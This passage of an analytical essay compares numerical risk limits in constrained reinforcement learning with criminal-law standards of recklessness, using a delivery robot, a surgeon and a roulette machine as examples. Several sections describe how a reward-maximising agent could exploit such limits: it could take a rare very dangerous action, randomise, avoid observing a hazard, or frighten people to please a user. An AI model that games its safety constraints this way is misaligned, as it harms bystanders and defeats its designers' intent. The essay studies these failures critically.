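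Suppose that on 2% of winter trips someone slips on the ice near the delivery robot, whatever the robot does. If the designer requires the probability of a nearby injury to be at most 1%, no policy is feasible. The obvious correction is to compare the robot's policy $\pi$ with a baseline $\pi_0$, such as standing still:

$$\Pr_\pi(\text{injury}) - \Pr_{\pi_0}(\text{injury}) \le \delta.$$

This excludes accidents that would have happened anyway, but it also lets harms and benefits cancel out. If the robot knocks down one pedestrian every hundred trips and spreads enough grit to prevent one fall over the same number of trips, the difference is zero, even though the pedestrian it knocked down would still have a complaint.

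To follow the law more closely, the cost function would have to depend on whether the robot caused the injury in each episode. Ashton suggests structural causal models, which represent how some variables directly affect others and can be used to work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Some cases remain difficult even with these models, such as when two causes were each enough to produce the harm, or when one acted before the other could. But an agent without such a model may also learn less efficiently, as in Ashton's example of a trading algorithm that is blamed for disorderly markets whether or not it contributed to them.

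The law and a numerical limit can also differ in how they treat other people's crimes. Under the Australian federal code, a "result" means a result of the offender's own conduct, so a person who sells a weapon isn't reckless about what the customer then does with it. Legislatures can cover such sellers by making it an offence to create the risk that someone else will cause harm. If a robot delivers knives, a constraint on every injury that follows a delivery would include injuries from the customers' crimes. The constraint is stricter than the ordinary legal rule in this respect, and the robot's designer may well prefer it.

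### Rules for acting and rules for blaming

A risk limit guides an agent's choices before it acts, whereas a jury uses the definition of recklessness afterwards to decide whether someone deserves a conviction. In *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, Robinson (2003) argues that a criminal code has to serve both purposes and that the drafters of the Model Penal Code failed to distinguish them. The argument builds on a general distinction Robinson drew in *Rules of Conduct and Principles of Adjudication* (1990).

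Rules of conduct need to be simple and objective, because ordinary people have to remember and apply them in daily life. Rules for assigning blame can be more complicated, since judges and jurors use them to examine one person's knowledge and circumstances. Robinson objects that the Code defines when a person is reckless but never separately defines the risks that people may not create.

Verdicts can be misleading about which risks are acceptable. A jury may acquit a driver who took an unacceptable risk because the driver didn't know a crucial fact, or because the lapse was not a gross deviation from proper conduct. Other drivers may then conclude that the risk is allowed. A designer who based risk tolerances on past convictions would make the same mistake and set them too high.

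Robinson's remedy is to define a "prohibited risk" separately. The definition would cover any substantial and unjustified risk if creating it departs from a reasonable person's standard of care, even if the departure is not gross. This is a better model for a risk limit than the definition of recklessness, because it describes the risks people should avoid, not only those bad enough to punish. The definition still contains no numbers, and Robinson thinks a code can do little more than list the relevant factors, including the probability and seriousness of the harm and the benefits of taking the risk.

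A person can also make the opposite error and believe in a danger that does not exist. Robinson imagines a law professor who sees violence on television, believes it threatens Tel Aviv, and still takes the family to a conference there. The violence is in Ramallah, and the children are never in danger. Under the Code the professor might still be guilty of reckless endangerment. A risk limit based on true probabilities would permit the trip, while one based on the professor's beliefs would forbid it. Stark would normally call people reckless only if their belief in the danger was reasonable.

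Legal blame depends heavily on whether the harm occurs, but compliance with a risk limit does not. Under the Code, reckless conduct that kills someone is manslaughter, a serious felony, while the same conduct may be only a misdemeanour if nobody dies. A policy with a 3% risk of death breaks a 1% limit even if nobody has died yet. Some legal theorists would like the law to work more like this. Simons's *Retributivism Refined* reviews a book by Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan that reduces criminal law to a single command against recklessness and makes punishment independent of whether harm results. According to Robinson, however, most American states give weight to results, and studies have found that ordinary people do too.

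People also tend to overestimate how likely an accident was once it has happened, so a jury may convict someone whose risk was acceptable when they took it. A numerical limit helps in practice here. If the robot's operator recorded a 0.1% risk of injury before the trip, the jury has an estimate that the accident couldn't have influenced and can ask whether it was reasonable.

Stark has reservations about separating prohibited risks from recklessness. Much of Robinson's argument concerns offences that mention a risk without requiring a particular state of mind about it, and Stark doubts that such offences are legitimate. But the problem with acquittals doesn't depend on those offences, because it arises whenever a defendant is acquitted for lack of knowledge.

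## One action, one episode or a whole policy: which risk is counted?

A 5% risk tolerance could apply to a single action, to an episode of a hundred actions, or to a policy averaged over every situation that might arise. A robot can meet the tolerance on one of these measures and far exceed it on another. Under the Model Penal Code, recklessness depends on what a person did and the circumstances they knew of, so the legal test is usually closest to the single-action measure.

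### Adding up small risks

Suppose a robot takes 100 actions in an episode, and each carries an independent 1% risk of harm. The probability of at least one harm is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

A designer who limits each action to 5% would approve all of these actions. A designer who limits the whole episode to 5% has to hold each action to about

$$1 - 0.95^{1/100} \approx 0.05\%,$$

and Boole's inequality gives almost the same figure without assuming independence.

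The designer also decides what counts as an episode. If each delivery is an episode with a 5% limit on the risk of harm, a robot that makes 20 independent deliveries a day at the limit harms someone on 64% of days. If the whole day is one episode, the same limit allows a risk of about 0.26% per delivery.

The Code doesn't specify how much conduct to judge together. A careful driver may have a substantial chance of injuring someone over a lifetime, but that doesn't make any particular trip reckless. The earlier roofer example is harder. If each tile has a 1% chance of hitting someone and the roofer throws 100 of them into the street in an afternoon, a jury could reasonably treat the afternoon as one piece of conduct with a 63% risk of hitting someone.

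### Two skiers

Philosophers have a similar problem with absolute prohibitions, such as the one against killing an innocent person. These prohibitions need a further rule for cases where it is uncertain whether an act would violate them. A popular one permits the act if the probability of a violation is below some threshold. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, objected that several acts can each meet this threshold but fail to meet it when considered together.

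Tarsney retells their example in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (2018). Two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. The marksman's moral theory requires killing a deliberate attacker to save others, but forbids killing someone who endangers them by accident.

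Suppose the threshold is 5% and each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. Shooting either skier alone passes the test, but shooting both fails because it carries a 7.8% chance of killing at least one innocent person. By this test, the marksman ought to shoot each skier but ought not to shoot both. The factory with two machines failed its value-at-risk test because the machines' risks combined in the same way.

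One reply is that the prohibition protects people individually. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (2008), argue that moral constraints rest on the status of individual persons, not of groups added together. Each skier faces a 4% chance of being shot while innocent, and nobody faces the combined 7.8%. This reply is more attractive for two skiers than for a delivery robot that passes a thousand people and puts each at a 1% risk. The robot injures ten people on average, even though no pedestrian can complain of more than a 1% risk.

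Tarsney replies that the threshold applies to each choice rather than to each victim, and that a combination of choices is permissible if its parts are. This holds even if the marksman can hit both skiers with one bullet, because the shot still involves two choices. Tarsney admits the awkward consequence that if the marksman can only shoot both or neither, there is just one choice, with a 7.8% risk, and it is impermissible. Whether the marksman may fire that bullet therefore depends on whether separate shots were also possible.

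Tarsney also shows how hard it is to say where risks should start to add up. Suppose someone may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others. Then a thousand people may each do so independently, and it seems that one person may do it a thousand times over a lifetime. If so, the same person could presumably take all thousand risks at once by pressing a thousand buttons, or by pressing one master button that has the same effect. Pressing the master button is a single choice with a 99.996% chance of killing someone. Tarsney thinks the least implausible place to stop this chain of reasoning is just before the master button, which replaces many choices with one.

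The obvious narrower option is to give each person a lifetime budget of risk. Tarsney rejects this because someone who had used up more of their budget could, for that reason alone, be forbidden to take a risk that another person may take.

Learning agents can have budgets of roughly this kind. Lu and Yi let a policy depend on how much of its cost budget remains, so two robots facing the same pedestrian may act differently because one scratched a car that morning. But this budget shrinks only when harm occurs, so a robot that took large risks all morning and was lucky still has its whole budget. It would be odd for a court to excuse someone's driving in the afternoon because they had hurt nobody that morning.

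The threshold also has to be justified. Critics ask why a 27% chance of wrongdoing should be acceptable and a 28% chance forbidden. Tarsney derives a figure from stochastic dominance, assuming that fulfilling a duty is better than any non-moral benefit and violating one is worse than any non-moral loss. In the simplest cases, the safe option dominates the risky one once the chance of a violation reaches 50%. Tarsney accepts that this seems far too lenient for a judge who might be punishing an innocent person, and allows for stricter principles.

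### A rare branch

So far, every action has carried the same risk. A policy can also have a low average risk even if it takes one very dangerous action in a rare situation.

Let $H$ be the event that an episode causes harm, and let $h_t$ be everything the agent has observed and done up to step $t$. An ex ante limit requires

$$\Pr_\pi(H) \le \delta.$$

A conditional limit requires

$$\Pr_\pi(H \mid h_t) \le \delta \quad \text{for every history } h_t \text{ that the policy can reach.}$$

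The ex ante risk is the average of the conditional risks, weighted by how often each history occurs. Any policy that meets the conditional limit therefore meets the ex ante limit, but a policy can meet the ex ante limit and still exceed the conditional limit after some histories.

Suppose that on one trip in ten the delivery robot comes to a crossing full of schoolchildren. It can wait, which is harmless, or push through, which earns a bonus but has a 40% chance of knocking a child down. The rest of the job is safe. A policy of always pushing through has an ex ante risk of 10% × 40% = 4% per trip, so a 5% limit permits it. But whenever the robot pushes through, it has already detected the crowd and forecast a 40% risk.

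An ex ante limit permits more danger when the crowd is rarer. If the branch with the crowd has probability $p$ and carries all the risk, a limit of $\delta$ permits a risk of $\delta/p$ there, up to 100%.

| Probability of meeting the crowd | Permitted risk at the crossing under a 5% ex ante limit |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% or less | 100% |

The policy uses only 4% of the 5% allowance, so the limit doesn't bind and its multiplier is zero. An agent that maximises reward would therefore push through the crowd even for a bonus of one penny.

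It would not help a human driver who did this to point out that nine trips out of ten were harmless. The jury would ask about the tenth, on which the driver saw the children and knew the danger. The designer has a slightly better argument, because they chose the policy before any trip began, when the risk per trip was only 4%. But the designer also knew what the policy would do in a crowd. Over 1,000 trips, the robot would meet about 100 crowds and knock over about 40 children, each time by following a rule the designer had approved.

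A conditional limit of 5% makes the robot wait, but only if it can detect the crowd. If its camera can't tell a full crossing from an empty one, the risk given what it has observed is still 4%, and the robot may go ahead. This also means that an agent can sometimes get more reward by not looking.

### Haviv's example

The crossing policy also creates a mathematical problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on Bellman's principle, which holds that the best policy from the starting state is also the best policy from every state it leads to. An agent can therefore plan backwards and ignore how it reached its current state. Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that a limit on an average can make this principle fail, even when only one policy is optimal.

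Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, work through Haviv's example. The task never ends, and the agent may spend at most an expected 12.5% of its time in bad states. With probability one half, the agent enters a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a state $y$, where it chooses once between two actions. With action $a$ it earns $10 a step and spends 5% of its time in bad states, and with action $b$ it earns $20 a step and spends 10%.

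From the start, choosing $a$ gives an average risk of 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%, which just meets the limit. Choosing $b$ gives 15%, so the agent must plan to choose $a$. An agent that started at $y$ would choose $b$, because 10% is within the limit and $b$ pays twice as much. At $y$, the first agent gives up half its income because of the risk in a region it can no longer enter.

At the crossing, nine safe trips allowed the agent to make a dangerous one. Here, a bad region elsewhere reduces the risk the agent is allowed to take at $y$. Chong and colleagues found that part of Bellman's idea still holds. The optimal policy maximises reward minus the multiplier times cost in every state it can reach, but the original limit isn't the right one to apply in those states.

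Their first repair is to change the limit along the way. If the policy reaches $y$ with probability $p$, and the average cost on all other paths is $c$, the remaining limit at $y$ is

$$d_y = \frac{d - (1-p)\,c}{p}.$$

In Haviv's example this is (0.125 − 0.5 × 0.2)/0.5 = 0.05. Action $a$ is then the only permitted choice at $y$, and the plan is consistent.

The limit can also become absurdly loose, as Chong and colleagues show with a lottery. Someone wants to be broke at most 30% of the time in expectation. If they lose, living modestly will leave them broke 20% of the time. If the chance of winning is 1%, the formula gives a remaining limit after a win of (0.3 − 0.99 × 0.2)/0.01 = 10.2, or 1,020% of the time, so the winner can squander everything. In their example, squandering the winnings is the best policy whenever the chance of winning is below one in eleven.

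Haviv preferred sample-path constraints, which require the limit to hold in every run with probability one, instead of on average across runs. In *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (1989), Ross and Varadarajan found that the two kinds of constraint are equivalent for some classes of problem but lead to different policies in many others. A sample-path constraint stops the lottery winner from squandering the money. In Haviv's example, though, no policy satisfies it, because half of all runs end in the region with 20%, whatever the agent does. A sample-path constraint is also a poor fit for a single delivery, which either hurts someone or doesn't, so any limit below one harm would rule out any chance of harm.

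Chong and colleagues therefore suggest limiting only the consequences of decisions. The designer would apply the 12.5% limit to the two regions that the agent can choose between and ignore the third. The agent then picks $b$ wherever it starts. This approach comes closest to the legal idea that people answer for the results of their own conduct, but it raises the expected time in bad states to 15%, more than the designer originally wanted to accept. The designer also has to decide what the agent controls, which was already difficult in the example of pedestrians who slip on ice near the robot.

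### Checking the limit at every decision

A designer could instead check the probability of failure in every state. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), propose this for systems such as self-driving cars. In each state, the agent takes the best-performing action whose failure probability is within the threshold. If no action qualifies, it takes the least unsafe one.

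This rule is hard to apply because an action's risk depends on what the agent does later. Lee and colleagues show this with a small artificial example. The agent can go left or right, and may pass through the same state several times before it fails or reaches the goal. Going left is more dangerous but earns more reward. The threshold is 85%.

| What the agent plans to do later | Risk of going left now | Risk of going right now |
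|---|---|---|
| Go right | 82% | 59% |
| Go left | 89% | 73% |

Suppose an agent plans to go right on every visit. It calculates that going left once, then right on every later visit, would carry an acceptable risk of 82%, so it switches to left. Its plan is now to go left every time, which raises the risk to an unacceptable 89%, so it switches back. A simple learning algorithm repeats this for ever. The agent won't go right on later visits as the 82% figure assumes, because the same calculation will make left seem acceptable each time. A driver can make the same mistake by treating each risky overtake as the last.

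Lee and colleagues solve this by making the agent remember its earlier checks. Once moving left has failed a check, it stays forbidden, and the agent settles on moving right. The practical version of the algorithm overestimates some risks, so it may reject actions that are within the threshold.

An agent can also do worse if it plans under an ex ante limit and then reapplies the same limit partway through. *When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state* (Osogami and Morimura, 2015) gives the example of a traveller who wants the shortest expected journey time with a variance of at most 360 squared minutes. The best plan is to drive to an outer junction and check the traffic there. If it is normal, the traveller goes on through an inner junction. If it is busy, they take a direct road, which takes 150 minutes one time in five and 70 minutes otherwise. The variance of the whole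 plan is 358.5, just within the limit.

In busy traffic, however, the variance of the direct road alone is 1,024. A traveller who recalculates at the outer junction rejects that road and goes through the inner junction. This traveller uses the inner junction in all traffic and could have driven straight there from home, so the detour through the outer junction always wastes five minutes. Osogami and Morimura found the same inconsistency in a traveller who minimises CVaR.

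They proved that the problem disappears if the objective is suitable, as expected reward is, and a policy that meets the constraint now is sure to keep meeting it later. A cap on the worst possible cost satisfies the second condition. But such a cap allows no chance of exceeding it, and few robots on a public pavement could meet that standard.

Time consistency is a weak safety standard. According to *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026), if no other policy is uniformly better than a given policy, one can construct conditional risk measures that make that policy optimal at every stage. A designer can therefore often make a policy consistent by choosing risk measures to suit it, whereas a defendant has to meet a standard set by someone else.

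Some constraints on individual histories reduce reward only slightly. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, derived a constraint that a planner can check for each history separately and that guarantees the overall limit on the probability of failure. They wanted to plan quickly, and their planner solved a problem with more than $10^{13}$ states in three minutes. On average, its solutions were only a few per cent worse than the best ones. The guarantee covers the policy as a whole, so a designer who also wants to cap every branch at 5% may have to give up more reward, and at the crossing the robot would lose the entire bonus.

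A long task also requires choosing how far ahead to look. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point out that when disturbances have no upper bound, nobody can guarantee a given level of safety forever. Their constraint therefore looks a fixed number of steps ahead from each safe state. Risk still accumulates across these windows, as it does across individual actions. With a window of 100 steps and a 5% tolerance, an agent could have up to a 40% chance of failure over 1,000 steps without ever breaking the limit.

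### After the first harm

A joint chance constraint, such as an ex ante limit on the probability of at least one harm per episode, gives a robot no incentive to take care after it has hurt someone. Suppose an episode is a day of 100 trips, and the robot hits someone halfway through and then takes route M, with its 10% risk, for the remaining 50. It will cause five more harms on average, but none of them affects the probability that the designer limited, because the episode already includes a harm.

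Making the limit conditional doesn't solve this by itself. After the first harm, the conditional probability of "at least one harm in this episode" is 100% whatever the robot does, so no action can comply. In Lu and Yi's table, the exhausted budget changes to a special failure value, and the violation probability is 1 from then on. Shen and colleagues' constraint applies only while the agent is in a safe state, so it doesn't restrict an agent that has left the safe region. When no action complies, Lee and colleagues' rule is to take the least unsafe one, but that doesn't help if every action appears to have a risk of 100%.

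The designer should limit new harm instead:

$$\Pr_\pi(\text{another harm after step } t \mid h_t) \le \delta.$$

With a tolerance δ of 5%, the robot then has at most a 5% chance of a first harm, at most a 5% chance of a second if there has been a first, and so on. The expected number of harms per episode is therefore at most δ/(1 − δ), or about 0.053. The limit on the probability of at least one harm does not bound this expected number.

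This also matches the law much better. A driver who hits one cyclist and then speeds through a crowded street is legally responsible for the second risk as well as the first.

### Tossing a coin

Randomising, which solved the CMDP earlier, is another way to meet an ex ante limit without making the dangerous action safer. Suppose roadworks close route R, and the designer limits the probability of harm to 5%. Route M has a 10% risk, so a robot that must commit to one route takes S and earns 4. A robot that tosses a coin between S and M has a 5% risk before the toss and earns 6 on average. But whenever the coin selects M, the risk on that trip is 10%.

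A conditional limit catches this only if it applies after the toss. Shen and colleagues' constraint holds in every safe state but applies before the toss, and they proved that under some technical conditions an optimal policy needs at most two actions in each state. If the policy takes the first with probability $w$, and the actions have failure probabilities $f_1$ and $f_2$, the requirement is

$$w f_1 + (1-w) f_2 \le \delta.$$

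For the robot, $w = 0.5$, $f_1 = 10\%$ and $f_2 = 0$. Only the average has to meet the limit.

Shen and colleagues tested a coin-tossing policy on a simulated point that had to reach a goal without entering dangerous regions. With a permitted failure rate of 17%, the best policy they found without a coin went round the regions and earned an average reward of 0.87. The coin-tossing policy earned 1.83 at the same failure rate. It sometimes crossed the gap between the regions, which would have exceeded the 17% limit if done every time, and compensated by taking a wider detour the rest of the time. Once the limit reached about 22%, the policy without a coin could cross the gap too, and tossing a coin no longer helped.

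For larger problems, Shen and colleagues train a set of policies under different limits and use a linear programme to choose which two to mix, and in what proportion. They describe the mixture as a combination of a risky, high-performing policy and a safe, lower-performing one. On Safety Gym tasks, mixing raised reward only where each further loosening of the limit brought a larger gain than the last.

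Tossing the coin is better than taking M every time, because it halves the harm. But a driver who tosses a coin to decide whether to run a red light, gets heads and runs it can't claim to have taken only half the risk. The driver knew the result before reaching the junction and could still have stopped. By contrast, someone who fires a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded doesn't know where the bullet is when pulling the trigger, so the risk on the facts they know is one in six.

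A designer can ban randomising. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an efficient algorithm for finding near-optimal policies that never randomise, under several kinds of constraint, including limits on expected cost. With such a ban, the delivery robot goes back to S and earns 4.

Banning randomisation does not affect the school-crossing policy, which does not randomise. The crowd appears by chance on one trip in ten, which affects the average in the same way as a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. A conditional limit rules out both policies, provided the robot checks it after the coin has landed in one case and once the children are in view in the other.

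## Does maximising reward under a limit contain a justification test?

The law lets people take even grave risks if their reasons are good enough. A risk limit measures only danger, so on its own it seems to leave no place for reasons. But an agent that maximises reward within the limit also weighs danger against reward. It appears to give up safety only in exchange for reward, and the multiplier looks like the weight it gives to harm. A designer could therefore argue that the objective already contains a justification test.

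### Harm at a price

The argument works best for a limit on average harm. With a multiplier of λ, the best policy maximises reward minus λ times cost. The agent therefore chooses a more harmful option 2 over a safer option 1 only if

$$r_2 - r_1 \ge \lambda\,(c_2 - c_1),$$

where $r$ is an option's reward and $c$ is its expected harm.

American courts have a very similar formula for negligence in civil cases, which Judge Learned Hand announced in 1947. As Simons summarises it in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?* (2010), people should take a precaution if its burden is less than the harm it prevents, counting harm as its probability times its size. For the delivery robot, taking route S instead of route R is a precaution that lowers reward by 6 and expected harm by 0.1. At a weight of 60 per unit of harm, the burden equals the expected harm prevented.

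Maximising reward under a limit also leads the robot to take risks on the trips where they earn the most. Suppose route M is closed, the limit on expected harm is 0.05, and half of the robot's trips carry urgent medicine while the rest carry pizza. Route R earns 40 more than S on a medicine trip, but only 6 more on a pizza trip. The limit allows R on half of all trips, so the best policy takes R with medicine and S with pizza. A court would have little reason to object to putting medicine first.

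However, the claim that the agent gives up safety only for reward is true only if the limit binds. When it doesn't, as at the school crossing, the multiplier is zero and harm carries no penalty. Suppose two routes both earn a reward of 10, but one causes harm on 1% of trips and the other on 4%. Under a 5% tolerance, the agent may take the more dangerous route even though it earns no extra reward.

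### A fixed quantity and a floating price

If the medicine orders stop, the limit still allows an expected harm of 0.05. The robot therefore takes R on half of its pizza trips, even though delivering pizza is no better a reason to risk someone's leg than before. The limit makes the robot rank its reasons for taking risks, but doesn't stop it from taking risks when all of those reasons are too weak.

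With only pizza to deliver and a limit $d$ between 0 and 0.1, the robot takes R on a share $10d$ of its trips and S on the rest. Its average reward is

$$4(1 - 10d) + 10(10d) = 4 + 60d.$$

Each extra unit of permitted harm adds 60 to the reward. This rate is the difference in reward between the routes, 6, divided by the difference in expected harm, 0.1. Changing the reward on R changes the rate but not the robot's behaviour, as the table shows for a limit of 0.05.

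| Reward on route R | Price per unit of harm | Extra reward per broken leg | Broken legs per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 5 |
| 10 | 60 | 600 | 5 |
| 100 | 960 | 9,600 | 5 |

The robot breaks five legs on average, whether each one brings in 1 or 9,600.

Governments have the same choice when they restrict pollution. They can cap the quantity and let the price of a permit vary, or set a tax, which fixes the price and lets the quantity vary. A risk limit is a cap, whereas a justification test is more like a tax, because its result depends on whether the benefit is worth the harm.

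A defender of the limit can reply that the designer asked that question when choosing $d$. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) says that people usually set such limits this way. The threshold refers only to harm, but benefits are the key consideration in deciding how high to set it. On this view there is a justification test, but the designer carries it out once, in advance.

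That reply is fair as long as the rewards don't change. If the designer accepted five broken legs per thousand trips because each one brought in 600 in extra reward, and that figure later falls to 1, nobody has judged the new trade-off acceptable. The designer would have to monitor the multiplier and reconsider the limit whenever it changed. That would be a sensible use of the multiplier, but the designer would still be making the judgement.

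### Where the law and the limit disagree

In Robinson's example, the risks of using dynamite may be justified if the aim is to build a hospital, but not if it is to entertain an explosives club. The danger is the same in both cases, so a chance constraint has to treat the two blasts alike.

Suppose a chance constraint's tolerance matches the law's threshold for a substantial risk, the actor knows the risk, and taking it without good reason would be a gross deviation from proper conduct. Four combinations are then possible.

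| | Good enough reasons | Reasons not good enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk above the tolerance** | The law permits it, but the constraint forbids it | Both forbid it |
| **Risk within the tolerance** | Both permit it | The constraint permits it, and the law's answer depends on the meaning of "substantial" |

A small risk taken for bad reasons is reckless only if the threshold for a substantial risk falls as the reasons get worse.

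The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* (2017) reports that some state legislatures have altered this part of the Code by leaving justifiability out of their definitions of recklessness or negligence, while others have left out the size of the risk. The Commission's own draft also dropped the word "unjustifiable" but kept the gross deviation requirement. According to its commentary, juries applying that requirement in close cases should consider how far the person meant to serve legitimate social interests and how likely the conduct was to serve them.

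### The surgeon

In the drafters' 1955 example, a surgeon performs an operation that will very probably kill the patient, because the patient has no better chance. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission cites the later official commentary for the general point that a risk may be substantial but justified, and gives open-heart surgery as an example. New Jersey Courts' *Reckless Manslaughter* (2004), a model jury instruction, quotes a state commentary that people may create even substantial risks without being reckless if they have a proper purpose.

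Suppose a patient has a 95% chance of dying within a month without an operation and a 70% chance with it. The designer of a surgical robot sets a 5% limit on the probability of death. If the limit covers every death, the robot can't comply whether or not it operates. If it covers only deaths caused by surgery, the robot can comply by never operating, but 25 more patients in every hundred will die than if it had operated. Raising the limit to 70% would permit the operation, but it would also permit a cosmetic procedure that killed two patients in three.

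An obvious repair is to limit risk relative to the safest available option:

$$p(a) \le p_{\min} + \delta.$$

Here $p(a)$ is the probability of death after action $a$, and $p_{\min}$ is the lowest such probability among the available actions. The operation passes easily because it is the safest option. Some shields that keep agents safe during training use a similar test, with a ratio instead of a difference.

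This repair works because the surgeon risks the patient's death in order to prevent it. It works much less well when the benefit is something other than a lower risk of death. Suppose a hip replacement would relieve a patient's pain but carries a 0.5% risk of death, while leaving the hip alone carries none. A ratio rule forbids the operation, because any multiple of zero is zero. With δ at 1%, the difference rule permits the operation, but it also permits a 0.5% risk that helps nobody.

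Ratio rules permit too much risk when every option is dangerous. If the safest course has a 30% risk of death and the rule permits up to double that risk, the agent can add another 30 percentage points for the smallest gain in reward.

The result also depends on when the comparison is made. A robot that drives into a crowd at full speed and then picks the least dangerous swerve has chosen the safest option available at that moment. The Model Penal Code deals with this problem in its separate defence for people who cause harm to avoid a greater one. Someone who recklessly brought about the emergency can't use that defence against a charge for which recklessness is enough. A relative limit needs a similar rule, or it has to apply from before the emergency began.

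### The roulette device

The opposite hard case comes from the legal scholar Larry Alexander. In his hypothetical, as Simons reports it, someone deliberately subjects an unwilling victim to a Russian roulette machine that is extremely unlikely to kill. Suppose the chance of death is one in a million and the user simply enjoys using the machine.

The machine meets every numerical limit used so far in this comparison, including the 0.005% limit on the risk of death. A 5% limit on the probability of any death in an episode would let the user try it on about 51,000 people, one after another.

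Alexander's own view is that recklessness should be a sliding scale, on which even a tiny risk can count if it is extremely unjustifiable.

Courts already treat a person's reasons for taking a risk as important in the gravest cases. In the District of Columbia, playing Russian roulette with another person is a standard example of "depraved heart" murder, the most serious kind of unintended killing. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission argues that probability alone can't explain such examples, which are so bad partly because the killer had poor or hateful reasons for taking the risk. An ordinary revolver is far more dangerous than Alexander's device, so these cases don't prove that using the device would lead to a conviction, but they suggest that a purely numerical test is incomplete.

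Even without its designer intending it, an agent rewarded for pleasing its user could earn reward by frightening people if the user enjoys that. The limit wouldn't stop the agent, and maximising reward would give it a reason to continue.

### Should justification alone decide?

Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan, with Stephen Morse, develop the sliding scale into a general theory in *Crime and Culpability* (2009). As Simons explains, their single rule is that people should choose only acts whose risks to others, by their own estimate, are low enough for the interests they are trying to advance to outweigh them. They must also discount those interests by the probability of advancing them. In symbols, an act is permissible if

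$$\sum_i p_i h_i \;\le\; \sum_j q_j b_j,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the person gives to a harm of size $h_i$, and $q_j$ is the probability they give to a benefit worth $b_j$.

The formula sets no minimum level of risk, and it covers the whole hierarchy of mental states. Knowing that someone will die counts as the highest level of risk, and wanting them to die is ordinarily among the worst reasons for acting. The formula adds risks to life, limb and property into one total.

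This handles both hard cases well. The operation is permissible because it improves the patient's chance of survival. The roulette machine is impermissible at any probability of harm above zero, provided the user's enjoyment doesn't count as a benefit.

Simons, who has also suggested dropping the word "substantial", agrees with part of this, but he rejects the idea that a single scale can measure all the reasons for taking a risk.

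One problem is that the theory criminalises trivial acts. Simons imagines Franklin, who strolls through a crowd only because he hopes somebody will bump into him and get hurt. The risk is tiny, but he has no good reason for taking it, so the stroll is criminal under the theory. Alexander and Ferzan give similar examples. Deborah drives carefully but gets very little enjoyment from it, which they consider a close case. Frankie drives just as carefully to the house of someone she plans to murder, and they conclude that the drive is reckless.

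Simons answers that people who share the roads generally consent to the small risks of one another's careful driving, or would if they thought about it, without asking whether each journey is worthwhile. Even Frankie's drive would probably be justifiable if she dropped a friend at a shop on the way. Consent helps explain why Alexander's machine seems so much worse than a car journey with the same one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. The machine's victim hasn't agreed to the risk and gets nothing in return. A record of reward and harm doesn't include that difference unless the designer adds it.

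Intention also matters to culpability. Suppose Kim and Larry both want to kill the same person. Larry fires at point-blank range, with a 99% chance of success. Kim wants a challenge and fires from across the room, with a 30% chance. Simons doubts that Kim is much less culpable than Larry.

The way risks are spread can also matter. Simons borrows an example from Leo Katz about a driver speeding to hospital. In one version, the driver imposes a 20% risk of killing a pedestrian to save one passenger. In the other, the driver knowingly kills a pedestrian to save five. The formula gives a five-to-one ratio of benefit to harm in both cases, but Simons thinks the certain killing is clearly harder to justify, and most people would probably agree. A designer who only multiplies probabilities by harms can't capture this difference.

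Alexander and Ferzan accept that reasons need sorting, and would have juries classify them as evil, antisocial, trivial, decent or weighty, with legislatures helping to set the weights. But their sample jury instruction gives no guidance on which reasons justify a risk. Simons expects that once legislatures added fixed weights, sentencing tables and official commentary, the result would look much like the criminal codes the theory was supposed to replace.

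These objections don't justify the fixed threshold, because none of them makes the roulette machine acceptable. They are more troubling for the designer of a learning agent, because the agent's reward is a single number that doesn't record consent or motive.

### Putting a fixed price on harm

A designer who wants the agent's choice to depend on the reasons for taking a risk could replace the limit with a fixed penalty for harm. With a penalty of 100 per unit of harm, a trip on route R scores 10 − 100 × 0.1 = 0, so the robot takes S for its reward of 4. If the reward for R were 20, the trip would score 10 and the robot would take R. Unlike a robot with a limit, this robot takes the risk only when the gain is large enough.

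A fixed price on harm also sets no upper limit on the probability of harm. Suppose a customer offers 1,100 for a delivery so rushed that the robot is certain to break someone's leg. The harm costs 1,000, so the robot accepts, and it will accept every such offer. A designer could avoid this by making the price rise steeply with the probability of harm, but would then have to justify the whole curve rather than a single number.

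More fundamentally, reward may not measure the benefits the law would count. According to Robinson, whether a risk is justified depends on the relative value society gives the competing interests. If the explosives club pays twice as much as the hospital, a contractor's robot may get twice the reward for the club's job. The user's pleasure in the roulette machine raises the reward, but under Alexander and Ferzan's scheme that pleasure would count as an evil reason and increase the blame.

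One way round this is to keep a third record, for benefits that could justify a risk, alongside reward and cost. The agent would still maximise reward, but could take a risky option instead of a safe one only if

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{extra benefit}] \ge w\,\mathbb{E}[\text{extra harm}],$$

where $w$ is a price that the designer has fixed with society's interests in mind.

This condition has to hold for each decision. Suppose again that half of the trips carry medicine, and that taking R instead of S brings a benefit of 40 with medicine and 1 with pizza. With $w$ at 100, the extra harm on R counts as 10. The benefit exceeds the harm by 30 on medicine trips and falls short of it by 9 on pizza trips, so the average net benefit is 10.5. If the condition applied only to the policy as a whole, the medicine trips would justify taking R with pizza, an excuse a court wouldn't accept from a driver who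 sometimes carried patients.

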